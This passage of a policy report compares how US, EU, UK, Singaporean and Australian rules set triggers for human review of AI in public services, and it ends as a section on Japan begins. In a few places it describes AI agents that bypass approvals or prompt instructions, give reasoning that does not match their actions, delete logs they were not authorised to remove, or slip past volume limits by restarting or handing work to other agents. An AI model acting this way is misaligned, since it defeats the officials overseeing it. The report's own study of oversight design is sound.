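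Other agencies reclassified tools as not high-impact, which exempted them from the minimum practices. The Department of Energy did this for two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory. The change may well be correct, since a general office assistant is not a basis for any particular decision. But staff can use the same assistant to reword an email or to summarise a colleague's disciplinary file, so agencies have to classify general-purpose tools by task.

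Homeland Security published its update in July, three months late. The update listed more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages, and some of the changes were hard to justify. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the border agency had downgraded a traveller identity tool without giving a reason and deleted its earlier risk management entries. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had moved a licence plate tool back to pilot status, although it had been operating since September 2025. Not all the changes reduced scrutiny, as the department also upgraded one airport screening tool to high-impact.

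Waivers have been rare. FedScoop's April survey describes one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a document search tool that should not have needed it because the Department of Energy had classified the tool as not high-impact. Agencies probably seek few waivers because they have an easier option. If an agency determines that AI is not a principal basis for a decision, the high-impact label no longer applies, and neither do any of the practices it requires. A waiver leaves the label in place and requires a risk assessment and annual renewal.

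OMB had not withdrawn M-25-21 by late August 2026, when Kupor's memo deferred to it. The personnel office's advice affects how agencies apply the definition in hiring but does not change the definition.

### Oregon and New York City

Some state and local rules tie review to the output itself and expect a person to check it even when little is at stake. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (June 2026) requires review before staff distribute an output or base a decision on it. A responsible person must confirm that the output is correct, appropriate and "something they are willing to stand behind", and should be willing to accept responsibility if it is wrong.

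An Oregon official who sends an AI-drafted letter is responsible for it whether or not the draft influenced a decision, which avoids arguments about whether the draft was the decision's principal basis. The depth of review still depends on risk. For low-risk internal work, the reviewer scans the output and verifies the facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates, amounts and policy references. Higher-risk uses need more detailed review requirements and concrete safeguards. For repetitive jobs such as converting scanned pages into text, the state lets a person check a sample instead of reading every output.

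In many cases, signing a document or closing a ticket counts as the review, and the office keeps a separate log only if it considers one appropriate. This saves a lot of paperwork, but it leaves weak evidence of review, because a signature looks the same whether the official spent ten minutes on the file or two seconds. Accepting responsibility may make officials more careful, but it does not give them time to read the file.

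New York City takes a similar approach. Its Office of Technology and Innovation's *NYC Use Guidance* (December 2025) tells agencies to "Ensure human review and accountability is in place", and gives priority to anything that could change people's rights, the services they receive or how they see the city's work. Staff should check outputs even when they look plausible, and confirm that each cited document exists and supports the claim. This goes further than Oregon's scan for low-risk work, though neither check would reliably reveal that an output had omitted a relevant document.

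The city intends to be stricter than its wording suggests. It calls publishing AI-written answers to common questions without staff review "poor practice", but describes entering sensitive city data into free online tools as "prohibited". The office also acknowledges that verification can take enough work to cancel the expected productivity gains, and asks agencies whether they have the staff to keep doing it.

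The city defines three levels of autonomy for agents. A supervised system needs permission before it acts, a monitored system acts unless someone overrides it, and a fully autonomous system acts without anyone intervening. These definitions would be useful for writing triggers for reviewing specific actions, but the city has not specified which actions require which level.

### Leaving the detail to agencies

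Friedler and Selbst make a good case for general federal rules, although Friedler contributed to the 2024 memo and is partly defending her own work. OMB's requirements have to work for software that detects invasive bullfrogs as well as software that assesses veterans' risk of suicide, so they must be specific enough for OMB to check but general enough for agencies to adapt. An income mismatch might be an excellent trigger for human review in a benefits office but useless in a visa office. A national threshold for model confidence would be worse, because the same figure can mean different things in different systems.

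The argument against this approach is that the agency choosing the rule also pays for the reviewers. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the Agriculture Department, says the government no longer has the resources to keep a human in the loop. Rojas would let AI agents work alone only with minimal permissions, continuous monitoring and a strong risk management framework. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, still favoured human involvement. If staffing determines when review is required, two people with equally serious cases may get different protection because one agency lost more employees.

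Outsiders also struggle to judge agencies' choices. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told FedScoop that agencies do not publish full analyses when they use exceptions, so nobody can check them. For deployed high-impact uses, OMB's inventory form includes questions about whether there is a fail-safe and an appeal process, but none about what sends a case to an official, how many cases officials review or how often they change the result.

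OMB could add those questions without setting any thresholds. Each agency would still choose its own triggers, but it would have to state them and publish its escalation and override rates. It should do the same for any use it excludes because officials review the output independently, since the exemption depends most on genuine review in those cases.

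## European Union and United Kingdom: decisions with significant effects

In the EU and the UK, a person's right to human review depends mainly on whether software made the decision alone. The American test is broader because it also covers AI that is only a principal basis for a decision. But the American memos give the public no rights, whereas in the EU and the UK the person affected can complain to a regulator or claim compensation. The EU also has the AI Act, which classifies whole systems by risk before anyone uses them. Its main duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027.

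### Article 22, step by step

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a ban, so an office can break it even if the person concerned never objects. The ban applies when three conditions hold:

1. Someone or something makes a decision about a person.
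2. The decision rests solely on automated processing of personal data. This includes profiling, which means using data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's health, reliability or finances.
3. The decision has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The third condition is easy to apply in a welfare office, because granting or refusing a benefit has a legal effect. The second, that the decision is solely automated, is harder to apply. The EU's data protection authorities count a decision as solely automated unless the human role is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", according to Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils. The person must also have the authority and competence to change the decision. Under this test, a decision is not exempt merely because an official touched it, as it would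 be if the condition were read literally.

A decision that meets all three conditions is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A welfare office can realistically rely only on legal authorisation, because it has no contract with claimants and someone who needs the money is hardly free to refuse consent. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records.

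When an exception rests on a contract or consent, Article 22 still gives the person a right to human intervention, to give their own view and to contest the decision. It leaves the safeguards to the legislature if a law authorises the decision, but the Court of Justice has said that those safeguards must also include human intervention. This is a request trigger, because the intervention happens only if the person asks for it.

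National law can go further. Germany's social benefits code lets software issue a decision alone only if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The agency must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would miss. In effect, these rules trigger human review case by case, although agencies still have to work out what counts as a reason.

### The SCHUFA judgment

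SCHUFA is a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. A lender turned down a loan applicant, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to delete anything incorrect. SCHUFA revealed the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act, so OQ went to court. The German court asked the Court of Justice whether Article 22 covered the score.

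In December 2023 the Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court also wanted applicants to be able to get an explanation. The bank could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, would not have had to do so if calculating the score did not count as a decision.

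A model's recommendation to refuse a benefit closely resembles SCHUFA's score because it states a conclusion about a person, and a busy official may follow it nearly every time. A generated summary is a less certain case because it may contain no conclusion. But if the official reads nothing else, the summary determines which facts the decision rests on, and a court could reasonably find that the official drew strongly on it. The argument about a gap in legal protection is weaker inside a single agency, which is responsible for both the software and the decision and cannot blame another company.

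The judgment leaves open how to measure strong reliance. The share of recommendations that officials follow is an ambiguous measure, because careful review and automatic acceptance can produce similar shares. In the invented welfare office, 3% of drafts contain a serious error, so a perfect reviewer would accept about 97% of them. Officials who accepted every draft would seem to be doing a much worse job, but their acceptance rate would be only three percentage points higher.

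In 2025, an Austrian court considered what officials did with scores from the public employment service's tool for estimating jobseekers' chances of finding work. According to Shoosmiths, the controls that counted against a finding of solely automated processing included training advisers to make independent assessments, routinely having people scrutinise results, discussing the outcome with the jobseeker, and providing a right to independent review. Discussing the result with an adviser gives a jobseeker a chance to point out information missing from the data, which a claimant who only receives a letter does not have.

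### Which public services the AI Act covers

The AI Act covers many systems that Article 22 misses, because a system can be high-risk even if an official makes every decision. *High-risk AI systems*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, lists eight sensitive areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and essential services. For public benefits, the Act covers systems that authorities use to evaluate eligibility or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim a benefit (text reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

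A system in one of these areas can still escape the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples:

| What the system does | High-risk? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit | Yes | It evaluates eligibility, though a case handler receives the recommendation |
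| Flags benefit applications for possible fraud | Yes | A flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal |
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about one person's eligibility | Yes | The answers materially influence the decision |
| Summarises medical reports | No | The case handler must review the relevant information in the reports |
| Translates an application | No | The translation is necessary but not decisive |

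These examples are useful, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The exemption for summaries has the same weakness as the American one for résumé tools. It removes the duties that could show whether officials read the underlying documents. The supplier must still register the system and document why it is exempt, and national authorities can request that assessment, but the supplier writes it before any case handler has used the system.

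The fraud example also matters to offices that build their own triggers, because a tool that picks out suspicious claimants for officials to investigate is itself a high-risk system, while one that only works out which official should assess an application is not. A trigger that sends a model's doubtful drafts to a senior colleague is probably closer to the routing tool, as long as it evaluates the draft and not the claimant's eligibility.

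### What oversight means under the Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the human oversight duty, which falls mainly on the provider (the company or body that develops the system). The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override it, or halt it with a stop button or similar control. The provider is also expected to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly mentions.

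Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not specify which outputs a person has to read. An office using a high-risk system must appoint people to oversee it, but could have them examine every refusal or only one in ten. The Act requires people to verify each result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Public bodies have most use for the technology in those fields, so the exception could cover most of their uses.

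The office that uses a system is its deployer and must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The office must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database, and the office must tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. Before first use, public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights and describe their oversight measures, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*.

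The list of what an overseer needs does not include time, although time could count as support. An office that gave a trained official ten seconds per file would struggle to argue that it had provided enough support.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The current dates are:

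- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses on the Act's list, including public benefits
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices
- 2 August 2030 at the latest for older systems intended for public authorities

The last date applies to systems already on the market or in service before the main rules start. They have to comply earlier only if their design changes significantly. A benefits office that began using a recommendation tool in 2026 could therefore run it until the summer of 2030 without meeting the Act's oversight duties. The period might be shorter for generative AI, since suppliers often replace the underlying model, which could count as a significant change. Until the Act's oversight duties apply, the requirements for human review come mainly from the GDPR.

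### The British reform

The UK kept the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* later replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). The last parts of the parallel police rules took effect the same day, according to the government's legislation website (*Automated individual decision-making*, 2018). The changes do not apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, 2026).

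Under the old rule, a public body needed one of the three exceptions before software could make a significant decision alone. Now it can usually rely on carrying out a public task. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, 2026).

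The restrictions remain for special category data, which includes data on health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Software may make a significant decision on its own using such data if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data involved. Without that consent, there must be a substantial public interest, and the decision must be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

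The restriction matters a great deal in welfare because it applies even when a decision rests only partly on sensitive data. Software could decide an ordinary housing claim alone, but the stricter conditions would apply if the claim included a doctor's letter about the applicant's wheelchair. An office without a suitable legal basis could use a case-level trigger to send every file with medical evidence to an official. This would be fairly easy to automate, although health information can also appear in unexpected documents, such as a letter about rent arrears.

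Shoosmiths notes that the old ban gave organisations a reason to involve a person before the decision, since meaningful involvement took the decision outside Article 22. For decisions without sensitive data, most of that incentive has gone. Human review can now come after the decision, when the claimant asks for it.

When an office makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated decision-making (ADM), four safeguards apply. The office must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO's draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (March 2026) distinguishes human intervention, which is a review the person requests after the decision, from human involvement, which happens while the decision is being made and determines whether the safeguards apply.

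The ICO expects the office to tell the person how to challenge a decision when it delivers the result, and to explain the particular decision, including the factors that contributed to it. The office has one month to respond to a request, which is a long wait for someone with rent due that week, and can take two more months if the case is complex. The reviewer needs access to the original facts and must consider any new evidence. Random spot checks do not satisfy the duty, because the person did not ask for them.

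### The ICO's test of meaningful involvement

The new Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", but it does not define "meaningful". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), another part of the draft guidance, gives five criteria. The person should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
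- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The ICO says officials should apply the criteria every time they make a decision about someone. Checking a sample is not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. An official must also review the decision before the office applies it. Designing the software or typing in the data does not count as human involvement. The office should record what the official did.

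Under this test, if the invented welfare office reviewed only a random tenth of its refusals, it could not describe all of them as human decisions. The fifth criterion also matters for summaries, including those the Home Office uses in asylum cases, because an official who reads only the summary may not see all the relevant data.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* gives some support to the ICO's interpretation. For the intelligence services, the Act treats a decision as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. Parliament set a stricter test for everyone else, which suggests that in a benefits office, a chance to intervene is not enough to prevent a decision from counting as entirely automated.

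The Act lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare whether certain kinds of human role count as meaningful. This could give offices the certainty they lack, and the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence of inconsistent practice. The power also lets the government, which makes a vast number of decisions about people, help define what counts as a human decision.

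### A refusal approved in ten seconds

Suppose a woman applies to a welfare office for housing support. A model processes her file and drafts a refusal on the grounds that her income is too high. An official opens the draft and approves it ten seconds later. If the office sends 10,000 letters a month, approving them all at that pace would take about 28 hours, compared with 1,667 hours to review them properly at ten minutes each.

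In the EU, the refusal has a legal effect, and the click is hardly more than a token gesture. The decision is therefore solely automated, and it is unlawful unless a law authorises it. If one does, the woman can ask for an official to review the decision. The office might argue that its staff are well trained and free to reject any draft. The Austrian case suggests that such controls help, but the controls in that case included routine scrutiny of results, which nobody can do for a housing file in ten seconds.

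In the UK, the official may have the authority and training that the ICO expects, but has not assessed the decision or considered the data behind it, so this decision is solely automated too. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says the regulator's guidance ruled out a "rubber stamp" even before the reform. Before February 2026, the office would have needed one of the old exceptions. Now it can rely on its public task if the file contains no sensitive data, provided it gives the woman all four safeguards.

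The office probably thinks an official made the decision, so it sends an ordinary refusal, without the explanation and the offer of human intervention that an automated decision requires. The woman gets no real review before the decision and does not learn that she can demand one afterwards. She would have been better informed if the office had openly let the software decide.

She can still use the ordinary benefits appeal, and she has a general right to object when a public body processes her data for a public task. Shoosmiths argues that answering such an objection will in practice require human review, at least of how the office makes these decisions, if not of her own case.

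Once the AI Act's duties apply, the same model will be high-risk in the EU because it recommends a refusal. The office will have to tell the woman about it whether the official reads every page or just clicks "approve". The system's logs may also record how long the draft was open. But the Act's oversight duty does not entitle her to have a person reread her file. DLA Piper, another law firm, sees the AI Act and data protection law as converging on the same operational expectations. That fairly describes what a good reviewer needs, but how data protection law applies to the woman depends on what the official did with her file, while the AI Act's application depends mostly on how the provider and the office equipped the official.

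### Who asks for a human

The main objection to request triggers is that they protect only people who know about them and can use them. In *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) argues that individual members of the public should not have to recognise and challenge faulty systems.

The reply is that universal review spends most of its time on decisions nobody disputes. Suppose that, in the invented welfare office, 60 of the 300 people with a seriously wrong letter ask for a human review, as do 240 people whose letters are correct. Officials spend 50 hours on these 300 reviews and, if they review well, find 60 errors, whereas 300 letters picked at random would contain about nine. Reviewing every letter would find the other 240 errors but take another 1,617 hours, or nearly seven hours for each additional error. An office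 that has to review everything without more staff will end up approving refusals in ten seconds each.

Spending seven hours of an official's time to correct a letter is reasonable if the letter wrongly stops €500 a month, but wasteful if it only asks for a form that the claimant has already sent. The reply is therefore a strong argument against reviewing everything but a weak one against reviewing refusals of essential benefits. Mackenzie-Gray Scott similarly sorts public tasks by how routine they are and by whether an error could interfere with someone's human rights.

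British police can withhold the usual safeguards for a solely automated decision if, for example, telling the person would prejudice an investigation. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* then requires them to reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Parliament required this review without a request because a suspect who does not know about a decision cannot challenge it. A claimant who cannot read a decision letter is in much the same position, but has no right to a review without asking for one.

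Request triggers also miss nearly all errors in the claimant's favour, because few people contest an approval. Some of these errors later become debts. A woman who receives €500 too much each month for a year may owe €6,000 by the time anyone notices.

Offices can use the requests they receive to find errors in other cases. The ICO tells them to monitor the results of these reviews, since frequent reversals may indicate a fault in the system. If an official finds that the model failed to use a claimant's March payslip, the office could search for other refusals with the same fault and reopen them. Reviewing the 60 requests would then help some of the 240 people who did not ask, but only where the errors share a cause that the office can find.

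## Singapore and Australia: approval before risky agent actions

An agent can do harm without making a decision about anybody, for instance by emailing one claimant's medical report to another, and asking who made the decision doesn't help much in such cases. Singapore and Australia have both written guidance specifically for agents, and both focus on the actions an agent takes. Singapore's guidance is more precise about when an agent should stop for approval and what the official should see. Australia's is more strongly worded but leaves more of the detail to agencies.

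### Who the Singapore framework is for

Singapore's guidance is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government body that develops and regulates the country's digital industries. IMDA launched the framework in January 2026 and updated it in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

The framework addresses organisations in general. Government agencies and companies both commented on it, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Neither the framework nor the announcement requires public agencies to follow it. A welfare office in Singapore could use the framework to design its approval process, but a claimant could not use it to demand that the office approve an agent's action before it is taken.

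One of its examples is a public agency, the Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which builds the state's digital services. GovTech gave its own developers two coding agents in October 2025 and a third in April 2026. At first it kept the agents away from critical systems and outside tools. It then began preparing to extend them to developers in other agencies and later to contractors, with central logging and a list of approved outside connections.

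GovTech also reduced the number of approvals by letting developers run an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the agent can reach. There, the agent could carry out some commands without asking for approval each time. This works well for code, because a mistake in the sandbox harms nobody, but it would not work for a benefits letter, which has to be sent to be useful.

### Four kinds of checkpoint

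IMDA recommends human approval at "significant checkpoints" and describes four kinds.

High-stakes actions include editing sensitive data, making final decisions in fields such as healthcare, and anything that may create legal liability. In a welfare office, an agent would have to stop for approval before changing a claimant's recorded disability status. An official could change the status back later, but other systems might already have used the wrong entry.

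Permanent deletion, payments and sending communications count as irreversible. An agent paying a housing grant to a landlord would need approval, since the office might take months to recover money sent to the wrong account. The category is large because it includes every message an agent sends. If an agent sent all of the invented welfare office's letters, reviewing them properly would take ten times the hours the office has available. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee everything agents do at scale, so an office would have to decide which messages are important enough to review.

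Atypical behaviour is closer to a case-level trigger than the other checkpoints are, because it depends on what the agent does in a particular run. IMDA's examples are an agent that opens a database outside its job and one that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. In a tax office, an agent that answers questions about filing deadlines would have to stop before opening someone's medical expense claims. The office needs a record of the agent's normal behaviour, which a new agent doesn't have.

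Finally, users can add their own limits to the organisation's, such as requiring approval for any purchase above a certain amount. Someone using an agent to apply for social assistance could insist on seeing the form before the agent submits it. Google and several Singapore agencies tested an agent on this task, and in a significant number of cases it included personal details that the application did not need, sometimes because it defaulted to sharing all the information it had. Applicants who set a limit could remove those details, but the people who trust the agent most are probably the least likely to set one.

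### What the approver sees

IMDA says an approval request should be short and clear, and should explain the risk instead of showing the official pages of logs. It can include a confidence score. A yes or no is enough when an agent asks to open a database, but an official checking an agent's plan may do better to edit it.

The framework describes how a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent translates a complex command into plain language. For a database backup, the agent explains where the copy will go and that the original will not change. A benefits office could do the same with a request such as "Reduce this claimant's payment from €500 to €320 from 1 July, because the March payslip shows higher earnings."

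A short request can be unreliable because the agent may have written it. If the agent misread the payslip, the request will repeat the mistake in clear and confident language. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. A safer design would take the old and new amounts directly from the payment system and attach the payslip, so the official does not have to rely on the agent's account.

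An organisation can require officials to write a justification before they approve or reject a high-risk action. If only rejections needed a justification, a tired official could avoid writing one by approving. Officials can still paste the same sentence into every request, so the rule does little unless someone occasionally reads the justifications. IMDA also suggests tracking how often officials override an agent and how quickly they respond.

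### When nobody can approve

IMDA recommends refusing an action by default if the approval process fails, including when supervisors are unreachable or no approval policy exists for a new kind of action. For example, an agent might try to merge two records that seem to belong to one claimant. If the office has never considered merging records, the software blocks the attempt.

With this default, an office only has to list the actions it allows, rather than predict every dangerous one. The list can still fail when an allowed action has an unexpected effect, as in the Canadian case study where an agent's replies closed people's requests.

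Refusing an action because no one is available to approve it can also cause harm. If an agent renews benefits at the end of the month and the only approver is ill, a refusal leaves people without rent money. For actions like this, the office should choose a fallback in advance, such as continuing the last approved payment until an official returns.

The office should also build the refusal into its systems, for example by giving the agent no technical means of releasing a payment, so that someone with that access has to do it. IMDA prefers this to instructions in a prompt, which an agent may bypass or "forget".

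### How one company sorted its tickets

The framework's most detailed example of sorting work by risk comes from a private company, Dayos, which sells automation software. Dayos uses an agent to handle its own staff's requests for IT help. Before switching it on, the company scored each type of ticket on three questions:

- How bad is it if the agent gets this wrong?
- Can someone undo the action?
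- Is it realistic for a person to review each step?

The scores put each type of ticket into one of three tiers.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | Who acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | The agent, once the user confirms; a reviewer later audits a selection |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to accounting categories | The agent proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it |
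| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions, releases of new software | People only |

The method is easy to copy because it classifies types of work in advance, without time pressure. The third question, whether people can realistically review each step, is the hardest to apply because a "no" could justify either letting the agent work alone or keeping it away from the task. For severe and irreversible actions, only keeping it away makes sense.

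The examples also show how easily a type of work can be put in the wrong tier. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible but puts permission changes in the top tier. The difference may be clear inside the company, but in a public office, someone given access to a confidential file by mistake can read it within minutes, and withdrawing the access does not undo that.

The 60%, 30% and 10% shares come from one company's IT tickets, so a public office should not treat them as targets. If the invented welfare office put 30% of its letters in the middle tier, officials would have to approve 3,000 letters. At ten minutes each, this would take 500 hours, three times what the office has, not counting the time needed to write the top-tier letters by hand. IMDA's account reports savings on software licences but no error rate for any tier, so the example shows how to set up tiers but is not evidence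 that these ones work.

### What "must" means in Australia's addendum

Australia's rules for agents come from the Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the federal government on technology. The agency published its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* in June 2026. Criterion AGT.1.2, which covers human oversight, is under the heading "Agencies must".

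AGT.1.2 requires agencies to keep a human in the loop or on the loop. The Digital Transformation Agency describes a human on the loop as someone who watches the system run by itself and steps in when needed. The criterion lists measures including "enabling human intervention processes for irreversible or high-risk actions".

AGT.1.2 does not define "irreversible" or "high-risk", and it does not call for approval before the action. An office could apparently comply by giving an official a live display and a stop button. That might be adequate for an agent that spends an hour assembling a report. But if the agent deletes a housing application, the file is gone before the official finishes reading the alert, so for irreversible actions, intervention is useful only before the agent acts.

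The word "must" also has limited force. In the main technical standard, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) explains that an agency must satisfy the required criteria to meet the standard, and it refers to "agencies that adopt the standard". Explanatory notes are not mandatory unless specified otherwise. The measure on irreversible actions seems to be one of these notes, but the choice between a human in or on the loop has its own "must". The DTA describes the whole addendum as "best practice guidance", though it expects agencies that use AI agents to apply it.

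An agency that wants to claim it meets the standard must arrange some form of human oversight, but it has much more freedom over whether an official approves each risky action. The standard is not legally binding, but it is more than optional advice, because an auditor could reasonably ask an agency why it had ignored a required criterion.

A later part of the addendum comes closer to requiring approval. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends "maintaining approvals for agent use of high-impact tools" and designing workflows so that agents cannot bypass approvals. The addendum lists both measures under "should", but lists kill switches, which shut an agent down, under "must". This ranking suits an agent that behaves strangely, since someone will notice and stop it, but is less suited to one that sends the wrong letter while appearing to work normally.

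### Australia's risk thresholds

The federal AI policy has firmer authority. Version 2.0 took effect on 15 December 2025, and the Digital Transformation Agency says all non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which include the main federal departments, must apply it. Defence and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

An agency first decides whether a use of AI is in scope. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* page lists the criteria, and a use only has to meet one. They include possible harm that is more than insignificant, material influence on administrative decisions, and a design that uses personal data. Another is that the use could significantly affect the public "without human review". Adding a reviewer could mean that a benefits agent no longer meets this last criterion, but it would still be in scope because it handles personal data.

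The agency then rates its use of AI in several risk categories. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), the highest rating becomes the overall rating. If every risk is low, the agency may skip the full assessment. If any risk is medium or higher, it must complete the full assessment, change the use until all the risks are low, or abandon the use.

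Unlike Canada's points system, this method does not let low ratings elsewhere offset one very serious risk. An agency that is uncertain must choose the higher rating. The rating describes the risk before the agency adds new safeguards, so promising more consultation or better records cannot lower it.

Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, a board or senior executive must oversee any high-risk use. Once an agency decides to deploy such a use, it must also report it to the Digital Transformation Agency and arrange a review at least every 12 months. For a medium-risk use, the agency only has to consider whether a board or executive should govern it.

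None of these thresholds requires an official to review a particular letter or action. The yearly review checks whether the system works as intended, and an agent could take many thousands of actions between reviews. The guidance does prompt agencies to think about individual decisions. On its *Human-centred values* page, the Digital Transformation Agency asks them how the decision-maker will keep final discretion where appropriate, for example by analysing the AI's information before deciding, but each agency writes its own answer.

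Many systems do not have a rating yet. Agencies have until mid-December 2026 to begin assessing new uses and until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing ones.

### The joint cybersecurity guidance

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published stricter advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and preventing them from taking high-impact actions without prior human approval. System designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. When an agent is uncertain, it should stop and pass the matter to a person.

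One of the agencies' scenarios shows why an agent's permissions are a poor substitute for human approval. Someone asks an agent to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, even though the person asking had no authority to order the deletion. The agencies would require a person to review any request to delete logs before the agent could act on it.

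Taken literally, the advice would rule out agents in most benefits work, which involves a lot of sensitive data. Security agencies have reason to be cautious, but they don't have to handle the backlog of claims. Still, their wording on prior approval is clearer than the addendum's and would be easy to copy into it.

### Five hundred notices, one at a time

All this guidance mostly treats each action in isolation. Suppose the agent at the invented welfare office looks for proof of rent in claimants' files. It searches the wrong folder, finds nothing, and sends 500 people a notice to supply the document within 14 days or lose their housing support. Each notice has the right name, address and legal wording. If one person in ten misses the deadline, 50 people lose €500 a month even though the office already had their documents.

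An office might well class a request for a document as low-stakes, so the request would not trigger a review. If the office instead treats every message as irreversible, an official receives 500 approval requests, which would take 83 hours to review properly, half of the office's monthly capacity. An official who opened the first claimant's file would probably find the missing document, but one who read only the notice would see nothing wrong. By the fiftieth identical request, few officials would still be opening files. Robodebt's fault also lay in the method behind the notices, so it affected many people at once.

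Checks for atypical behaviour may not help either, because this agent normally sends notices. IMDA recognises the risk from agents' speed and volume, and suggests rate limits as well as alerts when an agent repeats an action too often within a set time. These work well against an agent stuck in a loop, but one that sends 20 notices an hour could stay below the limit and still send 500 in 25 working hours. Australia's addendum requires continuous monitoring, which might reveal the pattern, though possibly after the notices have gone out.

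A cumulative limit would stop the agent once its total effect reached a set figure, however slowly it got there. The office could allow 50 notices of one type before an official has to review a sample. Checking ten of them against their files would take 100 minutes. If the fault affected every notice, the official would find it in the first file. The office could then write to the 50 people who had received the notice, and the other 450 would never receive it.

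The limit is much less effective at catching scattered errors. If one notice in five were wrong, a sample of ten would include at least one bad notice 89% of the time. At the office's usual error rate of 3%, it would do so 26% of the time. A cumulative limit can therefore supplement, but not replace, the review of individual high-stakes letters.

Limits can also apply to money. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, which caps the total bank transfer before each run at the expected salaries plus a margin. The company's hardware blocks anything outside the authorised limits. In a welfare office, a rule that sends any benefit cut above €100 to an official would miss 500 cuts of €30 each, but a €5,000 ceiling on total cuts would stop the agent before the 167th cut.

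The mailing or payment system has to keep the count and include every agent that uses it. Otherwise an agent could exceed the limit by restarting or by handing part of the work to another agent. Some large batches are legitimate, such as letters announcing a yearly increase in benefits. After checking a few drafts against the files, an official could raise the limit in advance for one type of letter and a fixed number of recipients.

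## Japan and China: rules written for generative AI in government

Under Japan's rules for generative AI in government, a project can count as high-risk just because nobody checks the output before using it. The extra scrutiny then applies to the whole project rather than to individual answers. China's guidelines give AI models a supporting role and require content review for public services, but let departments choose how much of that review people do.

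### Which Japanese offices have to comply

Japan's rules are in the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026), a guideline on how ministries buy and use generative AI. The agency wrote the first version with two ministries, and a government board approved it in May 2025. A revision from June 2026 took full effect on 1 September.

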